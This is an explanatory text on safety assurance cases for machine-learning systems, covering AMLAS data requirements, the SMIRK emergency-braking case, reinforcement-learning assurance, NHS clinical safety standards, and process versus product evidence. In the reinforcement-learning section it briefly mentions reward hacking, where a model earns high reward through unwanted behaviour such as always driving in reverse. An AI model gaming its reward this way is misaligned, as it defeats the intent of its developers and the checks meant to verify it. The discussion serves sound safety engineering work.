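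### Four properties of data

A learned model's data largely serve as its specification. Developers following AMLAS therefore write requirements for the data, grouped under four properties. In the stop-sign example, an imaginary team turns each property into something a reviewer can check.

| Property | Question | Requirement | Check and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the conditions of use? | All road signs in the images occur on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team removed those with other signs |
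| Completeness | Do the data cover the range of those conditions? | There are images for every viable combination of weather, light and so on | The team found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones |
| Accuracy | Are the measurements and labels correct? | Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | The team trained its labellers and inspected a random sample of boxes |
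| Balance | Are there enough examples of each kind? | Every sign in the Highway Code has an equal number of images | The team merged the rare wildlife signs into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |

Relevance and completeness are easy to confuse. In the hospital's assurance case, the claim that the training data included images from every type of scanner in use is about completeness. A claim about relevance would be that the developer did not train the model on images from scanners unlike the hospital's.

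A data set can rarely be complete, because the number of combinations it would have to cover grows so quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical data sets will have gaps, so the developer has to find the gaps and explain why they do not matter.

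Accuracy depends heavily on the people who label the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors after the three specialists labelling the images settled disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The check in the table also relies on the labellers' training.

A claim of balance has to specify the feature concerned. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model that predicted acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the patients in the data were male. Such a data set could contain equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and still be a poor basis for treating women. Merging the wildlife signs makes the numbers equal, but the detector can then no longer tell one animal warning from another. That may be harmless if the car slows down for all of them.

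A higher-level claim is that data with these four properties are sufficient. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, so they ask only for reasons to think that the data make one possible. Experts and statisticians are supposed to supply these reasons in a justification report. According to Paterson and colleagues, how to justify the data properties from a safety perspective is still an open question. A reviewer can easily count images of heavy rain, for example, but has no established way to decide how many are enough.

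### Testing the model and trusting the test

In the learning stage, the developers record why they chose a type of model, its settings and the training process. In the stop-sign example, they start from the weights of a network that already works in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles meet similar scenes. The record is evidence that somebody considered the choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was right, so the developers also run the finished candidate models on internal test data. If several pass, they choose a compromise between missed signs and false detections and record why.

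The verification team uses data that the developers never see, because developers who know which image caused a failure can find a model that handles that image without fixing the wider weakness. The team looks for realistic ways to break the model, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. It deliberately includes more hard cases than the car would normally meet, so the error rate in the test is not an estimate of the error rate on the road.

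Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests, typically by showing that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a result can have little practical meaning. A proof that a classification stays the same under any change in pixel values below 0.06 gives hardly any information about the effect of rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest tools that express the change as a level of fog instead. They add that proof techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

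Verification results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements, and claims about the data and the training support it indirectly. The main claim refers to a particular model and particular data sets. AMLAS marks both references as "assurance claim points", using the small black squares of the Goal Structuring Notation. At these points, the case must also justify confidence in the data and in the training process.

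Because of this arrangement, good records cannot make up for missing test results. But a model can pass every test and still have a weak case. Suppose the labellers always drew the boxes around partly hidden signs too small. The model would learn the mistake, and its undersized boxes would be marked correct if the same labellers had prepared the verification set. The argument about data should expose the fault, since it covers the verification data as well as the training data. AMLAS has no rule for how much a weak argument about data should reduce confidence in good test results, so the reviewer has to judge.

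### SMIRK: a published case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and published the whole safety case with the code and data. They believe this was the first complete application by anyone other than the method's inventors. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network detects one. The safety case has 34 artefacts, even though the driving conditions are very easy: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

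The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls "ghost braking". This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

To limit ghost braking, the team allowed at most one false detection per 1,000 images (0.1%) within 80 metres. Its scripts generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with geometric shapes, which represented all other objects. The team then trained the network and set its confidence threshold so that it met the limit on part of the development data. On the internal test data, the rate of false detections was 0.42%, more than four times the limit. SMIRK also uses another network to filter out images unlike the training data, which reduced the rate to 0.012%.

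Engineers from a firm that had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 new images, with these results:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

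The verification concluded that the model met all its requirements, but the complete component failed one of them as written. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The component had them in 2.3%, which was within the 3% limit applied in the test. This matters because several misses in a row are more dangerous than the same number spread over a long drive.

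The filter reduced ghost braking but also made the component miss more pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, and nearly all the extra ones involved one figure, a male construction worker who did not appear in the training images. Over the whole verification set, the filter raised the number of images in which the component missed him from 54 to 2,600, compared with a rise from 74 to 87 for the woman in the same data. The scripts put each figure through the same scenes, so the worker should appear in about a third of the close-range images. On that basis, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of the close-range images that included him, which is over the 7% limit. A separate requirement was to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues showed that the component met the limits for children, whom they treated as the most difficult group, but their paper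 has no such calculation for the worker. Outsiders can find problems like this only when a team publishes such detailed evidence.

The worker's case also shows that a claim about data can be true but offer little protection. The eight figures in the full data set included men, women and a child, in proportions the team had compared with Swedish accident statistics. But the team reserved some figures for testing, and the network learned from only three adults.

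In tests of the whole braking system, SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had hardly slowed down from 58 km/h when it hit them. These tests counted as passes because the requirement was to brake, not to avoid every collision.

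Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically analyse how the case would carry over to a real vehicle. The simulator contained only the objects they put in it, so the evidence about ghost braking covers a handful of shapes and no dogs or road signs. The component missed the pedestrian in 226 of the 1,031 images where the pedestrian was partly outside the picture. The filter was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

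Another gap is that the project largely removed the record of which industrial partner had contributed what, because the partners feared liability and were reluctant to put their names to anything. The paper still names the firms that led development and verification, but a reviewer who wanted to check the competence of the people behind a particular artefact would have difficulty finding them. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work.

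### Claims about deliberation

AMLAS starts after someone has decided to build the system and has defined what counts as safe. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, extend assurance cases to those decisions. Their top claims can be about goals such as fairness or explainability, and the claims below them cover the project as well as the finished system. Burr and Leslie object that common documentation tools, such as standard fact sheets for models, "work from the outside in" and do not change how a team thinks while it makes its choices.

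One proposed approach is to repeat a cycle of reflecting, acting and justifying throughout a project. In one example, a team plans a tool that ranks incoming hospital patients by their risk of getting worse. The team first reflects on its goals and settles on a top claim that the tool can help advance health equity when healthcare professionals use it in a formal healthcare setting. It then asks what could defeat this claim at each stage. For example, poorer patients may have had less access to diagnosis, so the training data may misrepresent how ill they are. The team acts by consulting clinicians and social care workers who know where the data came from. Finally, it justifies the top claim with statements about the project, such as a statement that it asked an independent panel to assess the data for bias.

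A team using AMLAS would also check for a shortage of data on poorer patients, under completeness or balance, but only if the safety requirements made the shortage relevant. AMLAS does not cover disputes about which idea of fairness the hospital should adopt, whereas ethical assurance requires the team to state and defend that choice. Reflection during ethical assurance may even lead the team to abandon the project, an outcome that is hard to record in an argument about a finished model.

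Claims about deliberation are weak because a claim such as "We consulted a panel of experts" is true even if the team ignored everything the panel said. Burr and Leslie go too far when they treat an early impact assessment as evidence that the project has achieved its sustainability goal for the design phase, since the assessment shows only that the team considered possible harms. For stronger support, the team would need to identify a decision that changed as a result of the deliberation, such as collecting new data after the panel objected, and then show that the tool's errors became more even across groups.

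### Models that learn by trial and error

AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and receives rewards, so it generates much of its data as it learns. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. It replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties still apply, but to how the model encounters situations. For instance, a simulator has to reproduce real physics accurately and cover the whole operating environment.

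Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, the vehicle succeeded in 60.2% of missions, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in 7.6% of missions, so the model went on to verification. It also passed 500 random trials at that stage. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate in these was 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should go back and revise their plans.

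The failure shows the value of independent verification, but the passes need scrutiny too. A rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it barely supports a claim that the true rate is at least 60%. The vehicle's time in unsafe zones was limited to 20 steps, but the tests reported an average over missions, and that average could be 15.9 even if many missions exceeded 20.

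The reward largely determines which situations the model explores, and so what data it learns from, yet in AMLAS-RL developers design the reward only in the learning stage, after planning the data. Imrie and colleagues intend to study this overlap between reward design and data planning. They also warn of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour, such as always driving in reverse. The verification team therefore needs measures that do not depend on the reward.

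### General-purpose models

Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, rather than generative models such as large language models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which deals with driving models that combine vision, language and action, finds that some existing assurance approaches are also much less applicable to vision models that follow instructions.

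Scoping is the first stage to cause difficulty, because a general-purpose model has no fixed task from which engineers could derive hazards. A hospital can instead write an assurance case for one use, such as drafting reports on chest X-rays. It can then name a hazard, such as a draft that omits a collapsed lung, and set a limit for it. If staff start asking the same model about drug doses, the case does not cover that use, even though the model has not changed.

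The claims about data are harder to support. A team can count its images of stop signs in heavy rain, but nobody can inspect every item in a collection that includes a large part of the public web, and the hospital may have no access to the collection at all. The hospital therefore cannot show that the original training data are relevant, complete, accurate or balanced. If it tests the model on X-rays and reports from a public archive, the verification data may not be independent either, because the model may have learned from the same archive. The hospital can reduce this risk by testing on its own unpublished images, preferably ones taken after the model's training ended.

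The learning stage assumes that the developer can explain how the model was developed. SMIRK's developers started without pre-trained weights so that they didn't have to rely on somebody else's training. A hospital doesn't have the data or computing power to train a large general-purpose model from scratch. If it adapts such a model with 5,000 of its own reports, it can make the full AMLAS argument about those reports and the extra training, but it has no development log for the base model. It would have to ask the supplier for that part of the argument, or mark it as undeveloped in the case and rely more on its own tests.

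## How are claims about deployment and operation broken down, and who makes them?

A model that has passed verification still has to work with a particular set of cameras, computers and people. The sixth stage of AMLAS covers this step, and engineers go through it again whenever they deploy an update. The top claim of the stage is that the component still meets its assigned safety requirements once it is part of the wider system. The claims beneath it are roughly these:

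- Integration: the requirements hold when engineers run the complete system through a set of realistic scenarios. Evidence: test results, the reasons for choosing the scenarios and, if the tests took place in a simulator, grounds for thinking that it resembles the real surroundings.
- Operation: the requirements go on holding in use.
  - The design tolerates the model's errors, because the system detects every predicted error that could breach a requirement and responds acceptably.
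  - The behaviour that people observe in use continues to meet the requirements.

AMLAS develops the argument about design in some detail but refers engineers to other guidance for the last claim.

In the hospital, one scenario could follow an image from the scanner through the archive and the model to the radiologist's list. Even a model with excellent test results fails in this scenario if the archive takes 20 minutes to pass on each image, because a radiologist may have read half the list by then. The hospital can look for such problems with a "shadow deployment", in which the model ranks live images but radiologists still read them in order of arrival. This puts no patient at risk, and the ranking doesn't influence the radiologists' reports.

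Engineers also need a way to check their assumptions about inputs while the system is in use. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The hospital's case rests on the assumption that patients are adults, so its software could read each patient's age from the image file and leave children's images in order of arrival. Other assumptions are much harder to check automatically, such as that radiographers position patients the same way as in the training images.

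The model will sometimes be wrong even when every assumption holds. Engineers predict these errors from earlier tests, record them in an "erroneous behaviour log" and design the system to cope with them. If a detector were right in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority vote over five frames would be right 94% of the time, but misses tend to come in runs, as with stop signs. Detecting errors can also cause new ones. SMIRK, for example, missed more pedestrians because of its filter.

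### Five claims after release

The claim that observed behaviour stays acceptable is too broad to check directly. For the hospital, it could break down like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays within its stated use | Software settings; observation of how staff use the ranking | Emergency staff use the ranking to decide who can go home |
| Operators are competent | Radiologists notice rankings that an examiner has deliberately spoiled | Temporary staff start work without training |
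| Monitoring detects drift in time | Calculations and drills showing how soon staff would notice a rise in errors | There are too few cases each week to tell |
| Incidents lead to correction | A cause and a tested fix for each missed case | Radiologists correct the queue by hand and report nothing |
| Each change triggers the right re-examination | A list of possible changes and the tests that each one requires | A scanner's supplier updates its software without telling the hospital |

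*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns robot operators against using broad labels such as "indoor operation" to state a robot's use. These labels omit conditions that affect the risk, including the robot's tools, its load and how close people come to it.

Competence depends partly on circumstances. An emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it. For example, a well-qualified hospital safety officer who can suspend the model only from an office computer cannot do so from home on a Sunday night.

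The same survey recommends that each monitored condition have a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone with the authority to resolve the matter. The hospital's weekly comparison has most of these, but it could be slow to reveal drift. Suppose the hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a week and suspends the model if it misses three or more. If the model misses 5% on average, chance alone will cause a suspension about once every 20 months, which is tolerable. But if the miss rate doubles to 10%, a suspension will take 14 weeks on average, even if staff carry out every comparison on schedule.

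Monitoring the inputs can be quicker. A jump in the share of images from portable machines is visible within days, but it is only a reason to investigate, because the model may handle the new mix well.

After an incident, staff should protect people first, then preserve the evidence, find the technical and organisational causes, and test the correction before the system returns to service. Near misses matter too, because if radiologists move misplaced images up the queue without reporting it, no patient is harmed and the incident log stays empty. A lack of recorded harm can also be due to light use, careful operators or luck. Car manufacturers will face the same difficulty when they monitor automated driving systems in service under the UN rules.

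In work for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote an argument template for changes. It has three main claims: the agreed changes are adequate, engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The third claim is easy to forget, but moving training to a new cloud service, for example, may alter the next version of the model in ways that nobody requested.

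### Which claims survive retraining?

Suppose the hospital finds from its weekly comparisons that version 3.1 often misses collapsed lungs on images from portable machines. The developer retrains the model with more such images and issues version 3.2. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends linking each change to the specific claims, assumptions and tests it affects, which would avoid redoing the whole case. For the hospital's case, the result might be as follows.

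| Part of the case | Still valid? | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: using version 3.1 is acceptably safe | No | Argue the claim for version 3.2 |
| Context: adult patients, one department | Yes | Confirm that the intended use is the same |
| Assumption: a radiologist reads every image the same day | Yes | Confirm that staffing and workload are the same |
| Claim 1: the model puts 95% of collapsed lungs in the urgent group | No | Test version 3.2 on images that the developer has not used |
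| Claim 2: the training images came from every type of scanner | Partly | Keep the records for the old images if the developer used them again, and obtain records for the new ones |
| Claim 3: staff compare rankings with reports every week | Partly | Keep the procedure, reconsider the limit, and start a new log |
| Claim 4: a safety officer can suspend the model | Yes | Tell the officer about the new version |
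| Side-claim: claims 1 to 4 cover every credible way to delay an urgent reading | Unknown | Repeat the hazard analysis for what has changed |

The hospital cannot replace its own test for claim 1 with an improvement reported by the developer, because the developer's test images may come from a different mix of machines. Suppose version 3.1 missed 2% of urgent cases on images from fixed scanners and 20% on images from portable machines, and that retraining changed these rates to 4% and 8%. If half of the developer's test images come from portable machines, the developer will report that misses fell from 11% to 6%. In a hospital where one urgent image in ten comes from a portable machine, misses will rise from 3.8% to 4.4%.

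Version 3.2 would still satisfy claim 1, although it is worse for this hospital. On 400 images, the difference comes to two or three extra misses, which could easily be chance. The hospital would be more likely to notice the difference if it ran both versions on the same images and compared the results for each type of machine. It would also have to leave out any images it had sent to the developer as examples of mistakes.

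The side-claim needs attention because version 3.2 might find more collapsed lungs simply by marking far more images urgent. A model that marked every image urgent would satisfy claim 1 but be useless. The original case didn't limit the size of the urgent group, which did no harm while version 3.1 happened to keep it small.

### Assurance that can lapse

Some frameworks allow for such changes from the start. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose one for the US Department of Defense. They work for the department, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The top claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life cycle. This is broader than a safety claim, because a harmless system that doesn't work would not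 satisfy it.

The process has three phases:

1. Prepare for assurance. The developers describe the mission and the system, including foreseeable misuse. They break the top claim into sub-claims and decide what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will accept it.
2. Establish assurance. The developers assess the system, analyse the results, make improvements and check that these worked. They repeat the cycle until the reviewers accept the case for the top claim.
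3. Maintain assurance. Once the system is in use, the people responsible monitor it, collect feedback from operators, control its versions and deal with incidents. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they identify a potential risk that nobody had anticipated.

An "assurance plan", which the developers write in the first phase, connects the phases. It sets out activities, responsibilities, schedules and resources, along with the protocols for maintaining assurance later. Retraining counts as a modification, so one person has to submit a request with the required information, another has to review it, and staff have to verify that each site is running the correct version. The plan would be a natural place for a table like the hospital's.

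Kapusta and colleagues want a single case partly because separate reviews can miss risks that span more than one area. Penetration testers may look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither might ask whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a specially designed pattern. A single case should also save time, since developers would not have to repeat similar tests for each office.

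The framework contains no thresholds for acceptable risk, and developers choose their own methods of assessment. A programme could therefore reassess its system every five years and still follow the process. The definition of "assured" is also weak, because it depends on whether the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case, and commanders in a hurry might accept a poor case. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will require more detail, and they leave each organisation to decide who does what.

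### One party's claim is another's assumption

When several companies contribute to a system, each can make a case for the part it controls. Adler and Klaes describe such modular cases as a set of guarantees and demands. For example, the supplier of a safety component that reports whether a worker is in a dangerous area guarantees that the report is correct, assuming the camera input is free of certain faults. The camera's supplier has to guarantee that those faults are absent, and the manufacturer of the whole system checks that this guarantee matches the first supplier's assumption.

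Some assumptions cannot be satisfied by any other component. An infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, so the case assumes that their clothes let enough heat through. The manufacturer can turn this assumption into a condition of use, such as a rule against certain jackets. The company that operates the system then has to show that its workers obey the rule. If workers in a cold store all wear insulated jackets, the camera may fail to detect anyone, even if the supplier's and manufacturer's cases are both sound.

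Adler and Klaes present a formalised case, called a Digital Dependability Identity, as one way to make the connections easier to check. It links to the hazard analysis, the system's design and models of how faults spread, so a reader can trace where an assumption came from. This helps the manufacturer fit the parts together, but someone still has to visit the cold store to check whether the assumption about the jackets is true.

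### Two standards for one product

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the argument between the manufacturers of health IT systems and the health organisations that deploy them. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the two standards date from 2009, with DCB0129 applying to manufacturers and DCB0160 to deploying organisations. Each party must manage clinical risks and produce a safety case, supervised by a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety.

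A manufacturer can reuse its case for every customer, but each health organisation has to assess its own deployment. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a guide for deployers, explains that the manufacturer must share its safety case report, which covers the risks it found, the controls it built in, and any controls it has transferred to the deployer. For instance, if the developer of the X-ray model transferred same-day reading as a control, the hospital would have to show under DCB0160 that same-day reading happens.

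Health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Since July 2025, the law has allowed standards that organisations "must comply" with, and since February 2026 it has also allowed duties on IT providers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. Focus groups had already identified AI and monitoring after deployment as weak points. In October, the government accepted 44 recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government plans to rely less on one-off approval of AI medical devices and to monitor them throughout their use.

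Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, measured how often deployed systems have the two cases. They sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 204 replied. The replies covered 14,747 deployments, though many organisations could not give the safety status of theirs. The percentages below are based on roughly 8,500 to 9,300 deployments and add up to slightly more than 100 because not every organisation answered every question.

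| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

About a fifth of the deployers' cases therefore had no manufacturer's case on record to support them. These hospitals had made claims about local use, but the claims about the product were missing or could not be found.

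The figures cover all kinds of digital health technology, with no separate result for machine learning. Poor record-keeping may make compliance look worse than it is. One organisation said that suppliers should provide the manufacturer's case by default, but that it kept no record of this. On the other hand, some organisations interpreted the standards narrowly and counted few systems. Hospital and other provider trusts reported anything from 3 to 1,115 systems. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the cases, and they warn that some are barely adapted templates, copies from other organisations, or documents that nobody updated after the system changed.

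A council of clinical safety officers disagrees with Oskrochi and colleagues about how much this matters for old software. The council argued in 2024 that systems which have run for many years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with the example of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease. An error in one supplier's version went undiscovered or uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. The example shows that years without complaints are weak evidence that a system is working properly, though it doesn't show that old systems are as risky as new ones.

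Staffing is one likely cause of the low figures. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes a follow-up analysis by the researchers, which found that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. Since the average trust reported 107 systems, each full-time officer would be responsible for about 80. The real load is probably heavier, because most officers have other duties. Still, 13 organisations reported both cases for every system they used, including one with 50 systems.

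### Duties by role

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides security work by role. Developers create or adapt a model, System Operators deploy it, and Data Custodians control the data. One organisation can have several roles. A hospital that buys an X-ray model is a System Operator, and probably a Data Custodian for its own images. If it adapts a general-purpose model using its own reports, it becomes a Developer too.

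The code is voluntary and has 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. The government intended it as the basis for an international standard. Several provisions specify what one party must tell the next. A Developer who cannot resolve a security threat must tell the System Operator, who must inform users. System Operators must test a system, with the Developer's support, before they deploy it.

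The code distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and some of the most useful steps are only recommendations. Developers must keep an audit trail of the design, but the code only recommends sharing this documentation with operators and sharing test findings. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but the code only recommends analysing the logs for drift, so an operator could meet every requirement without anyone reading the logs. The code also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. An assurance case that cites the code should therefore specify which recommendations each party follows.

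### When the buyer cannot check

A buyer may have to rely on a supplier's claims without seeing the evidence. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, a policy brief from the Alan Turing Institute, examine this problem for intelligence and security bodies. These bodies need industry's skills and cannot afford to build everything themselves. But when a supplier carries out part of the design or development, the buyer loses direct oversight of it. Suppliers can be reluctant to reveal intellectual property or performance figures, and they may depend on suppliers of their own whom the buyer has never heard of. (Some AI companies show outside evaluators evidence that their customers never see.)

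In terms of modular cases, the buyer receives a guarantee but cannot inspect the argument for it. A supplier might claim that it removed all illegally obtained data before training. If the buyer cannot see the data records, that claim is effectively an assumption in the buyer's own case, even if the case cites a signed document from the supplier as evidence.

Powell and Oswald propose a "system card", a template on which the supplier and customer document the system's legal, ethical, security, performance and supply-chain properties. Guidance would explain what evidence each entry needs. Contracts would oblige suppliers to share that evidence, and might allow audits and spot checks. Start-ups with few staff may be unable to meet these demands, so the customer could lose access to good products. The brief recommends trials of the template but does not report any results.

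It also warns that assurance "can easily become a rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer does not examine the case rigorously. Contract clauses cannot prevent this, because they give the buyer access to evidence but do not provide reviewers who have the time and skill to assess it. Powell and Oswald therefore recommend investing in reviewers with technical, legal and ethical expertise. The NHS figures support their concern. Health organisations in England already have the right to request a manufacturer's safety case, but they had no record of one for about three quarters of the deployments with usable data.

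## How does a claim about an organisation or process support a claim about the system?

A hospital that cannot inspect the evidence behind an X-ray model may still know a good deal about the developer, for instance that its engineers are well qualified and that somebody reviews every release. To conclude anything about the model from this, the hospital has to reason in four steps:

1. The developer is competent, so its staff follow a sound process.
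2. They follow a sound process, so they find most of the faults and either remove them or restrict the model's use.
3. They dealt with most of the faults, so few remain.
4. Few faults remain, so the model will rarely fail.

Step 1 fails if a deadline makes competent people skip reviews, or if a subcontractor did the work. Step 2 fails if the reviewers tend to overlook the same things as the developers, or if a correction introduces a new fault. Step 3 depends on how many faults there were to begin with. A process that catches 90% of them leaves 2 if there were 20 and 20 if there were 200, so a long list of corrected faults may mean that the reviewers were thorough or that the developers introduced many faults.

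Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A team could remove all of those faults without users noticing any difference, yet miss one that affects every tenth image. The model may also meet its requirements exactly and still cause harm because the requirements were wrong.

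Doubts accumulate along the chain. If an assessor thinks each of the four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of holding. The other 34% is the chance that the developer's competence gives the hospital no reason to trust this model. It is not the chance that the model is bad, since careless teams sometimes build good models.

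### Process or product?

Many software standards, including IEC 61508, use claims about the development process to support claims about the system's failure rate, because nobody can measure very low failure rates in advance. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, object that there is a "large inductive gap" between a rigorous process and a particular failure rate. Good methods make a low rate more plausible, but engineers have no accepted way to calculate how low it will be.

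Other critics want assessors to look at the product instead. *On Software Certification* (2010) imagines regulators who certify a baby walker by evaluating the manufacturer's development process, list of materials, test plan and test results. None of these steps requires the regulators to pick up a walker and see whether it tips over. *Software Safety Arguments* adds that experience in service often cannot settle whether a prescribed process achieved the required safety. Investigators have difficulty detecting software failures in accidents, companies keep failure data to themselves, and the required failure rates are extremely low. (Researchers have nevertheless tried to find out whether better processes go with safer products.)

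Those who favour process evidence can fairly reply that evidence about a product also comes from a process. A test report has little value if the testers were incompetent or tested the wrong version. Standards also record decades of experience of how software projects go wrong. *Software Certification* criticises both people who ignore that experience when they write an assurance case and people who think compliance with a standard is enough.

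Habli and colleagues propose that claims about the system should form the main argument, and claims about the process should justify trust in the evidence. Their example is a long-range air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely. The main argument is that engineers implemented the safety interlock in two different ways, so that a single fault is less likely to defeat both. Tests and a mathematical analysis support the claims about each version. A separate argument about the process supports the tests. Its claims are that the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, that they produced and ran the test cases systematically, and that every safety requirement has tests that trace back to it.

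The second interlock reduces how often the missile's software fails, whereas better testers only make the engineers more confident in what they already believe. Under the settlement, the rigour of a process should therefore depend on how heavily the main argument relies on the evidence that process produces, which is more sensible than applying the same measures to everything.

A quick way to test whether an organisational claim belongs in a case is to check whether it supports an item of evidence. The claim that competent radiologists labelled the hospital's test images belongs because it supports the test result. A certificate showing that the developer's sales staff had safety training supports no item of evidence, so the hospital can leave it out.

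### The argument implicit in an aviation standard

DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, is a useful test of whether claims about a process are distinct from claims about the system. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015), compliance with the standard's predecessor was the primary route to regulatory approval for about two decades. DO-178C lists objectives for developers but does not directly explain how meeting them makes software safe.

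Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, wrote out the missing argument. They kept to the wording of the standard and speculated as little as possible. DO-178C assigns software to levels according to the worst effect that its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, which has no objectives. At Level D, the main argument has only two claims beneath the top one:

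- The software's high-level requirements correctly develop those that the aircraft system assigns to it.
- The program that runs on the aircraft correctly implements the high-level requirements.

A second argument, about confidence, contains claims that five processes were adequate: planning, checking the verification results, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. So the objectives divide quite cleanly along the lines that Habli and colleagues recommend, although the standard mixes them together.

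At the stricter levels, a growing share of the additional requirements concerns confidence. Everything Level A adds to Level B, such as having independent people carry out more of the checks, belongs in the confidence argument. A developer of the most critical software, at Level A, therefore has to make the same main argument as a developer at Level B, but with better grounds for believing it.

Holloway and Graydon also found that the argument depends on a separate safety process outside the standard. The argument goes from "the software is correct" to "the software is safe", which is normally a mistake. This step works here only because the safety process is supposed to put everything needed for safety into the requirements. If that process overlooks a hazard, developers who follow DO-178C will correctly implement flawed requirements.

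Many of the side-claims are missing too. Where neither the standard nor its supporting document explained why certain objectives were sufficient, Holloway and Graydon could write only that meeting them "is sufficient for Level D software". They report that people generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed less about why, and even less about why an objective starts at one level and not another. This makes the standard harder to adapt to learned models, because an engineer who doesn't know what an objective was for cannot tell whether a substitute would serve the same purpose.

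### Why testing alone falls short

When the reliability target is modest, testing the system can be enough, without relying on uncertain arguments from process. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate that 4,602 uses without a failure justify 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. They assume that the tests resemble real use and that the testers recognise every failure.

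For demanding targets, Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing takes impossibly long. Suppose a system has run for T hours without failing, and nobody has any other information about it. On their model, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of surviving the next 10,000 is about 9%. Critical systems on airliners are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. To have even a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 114 years.

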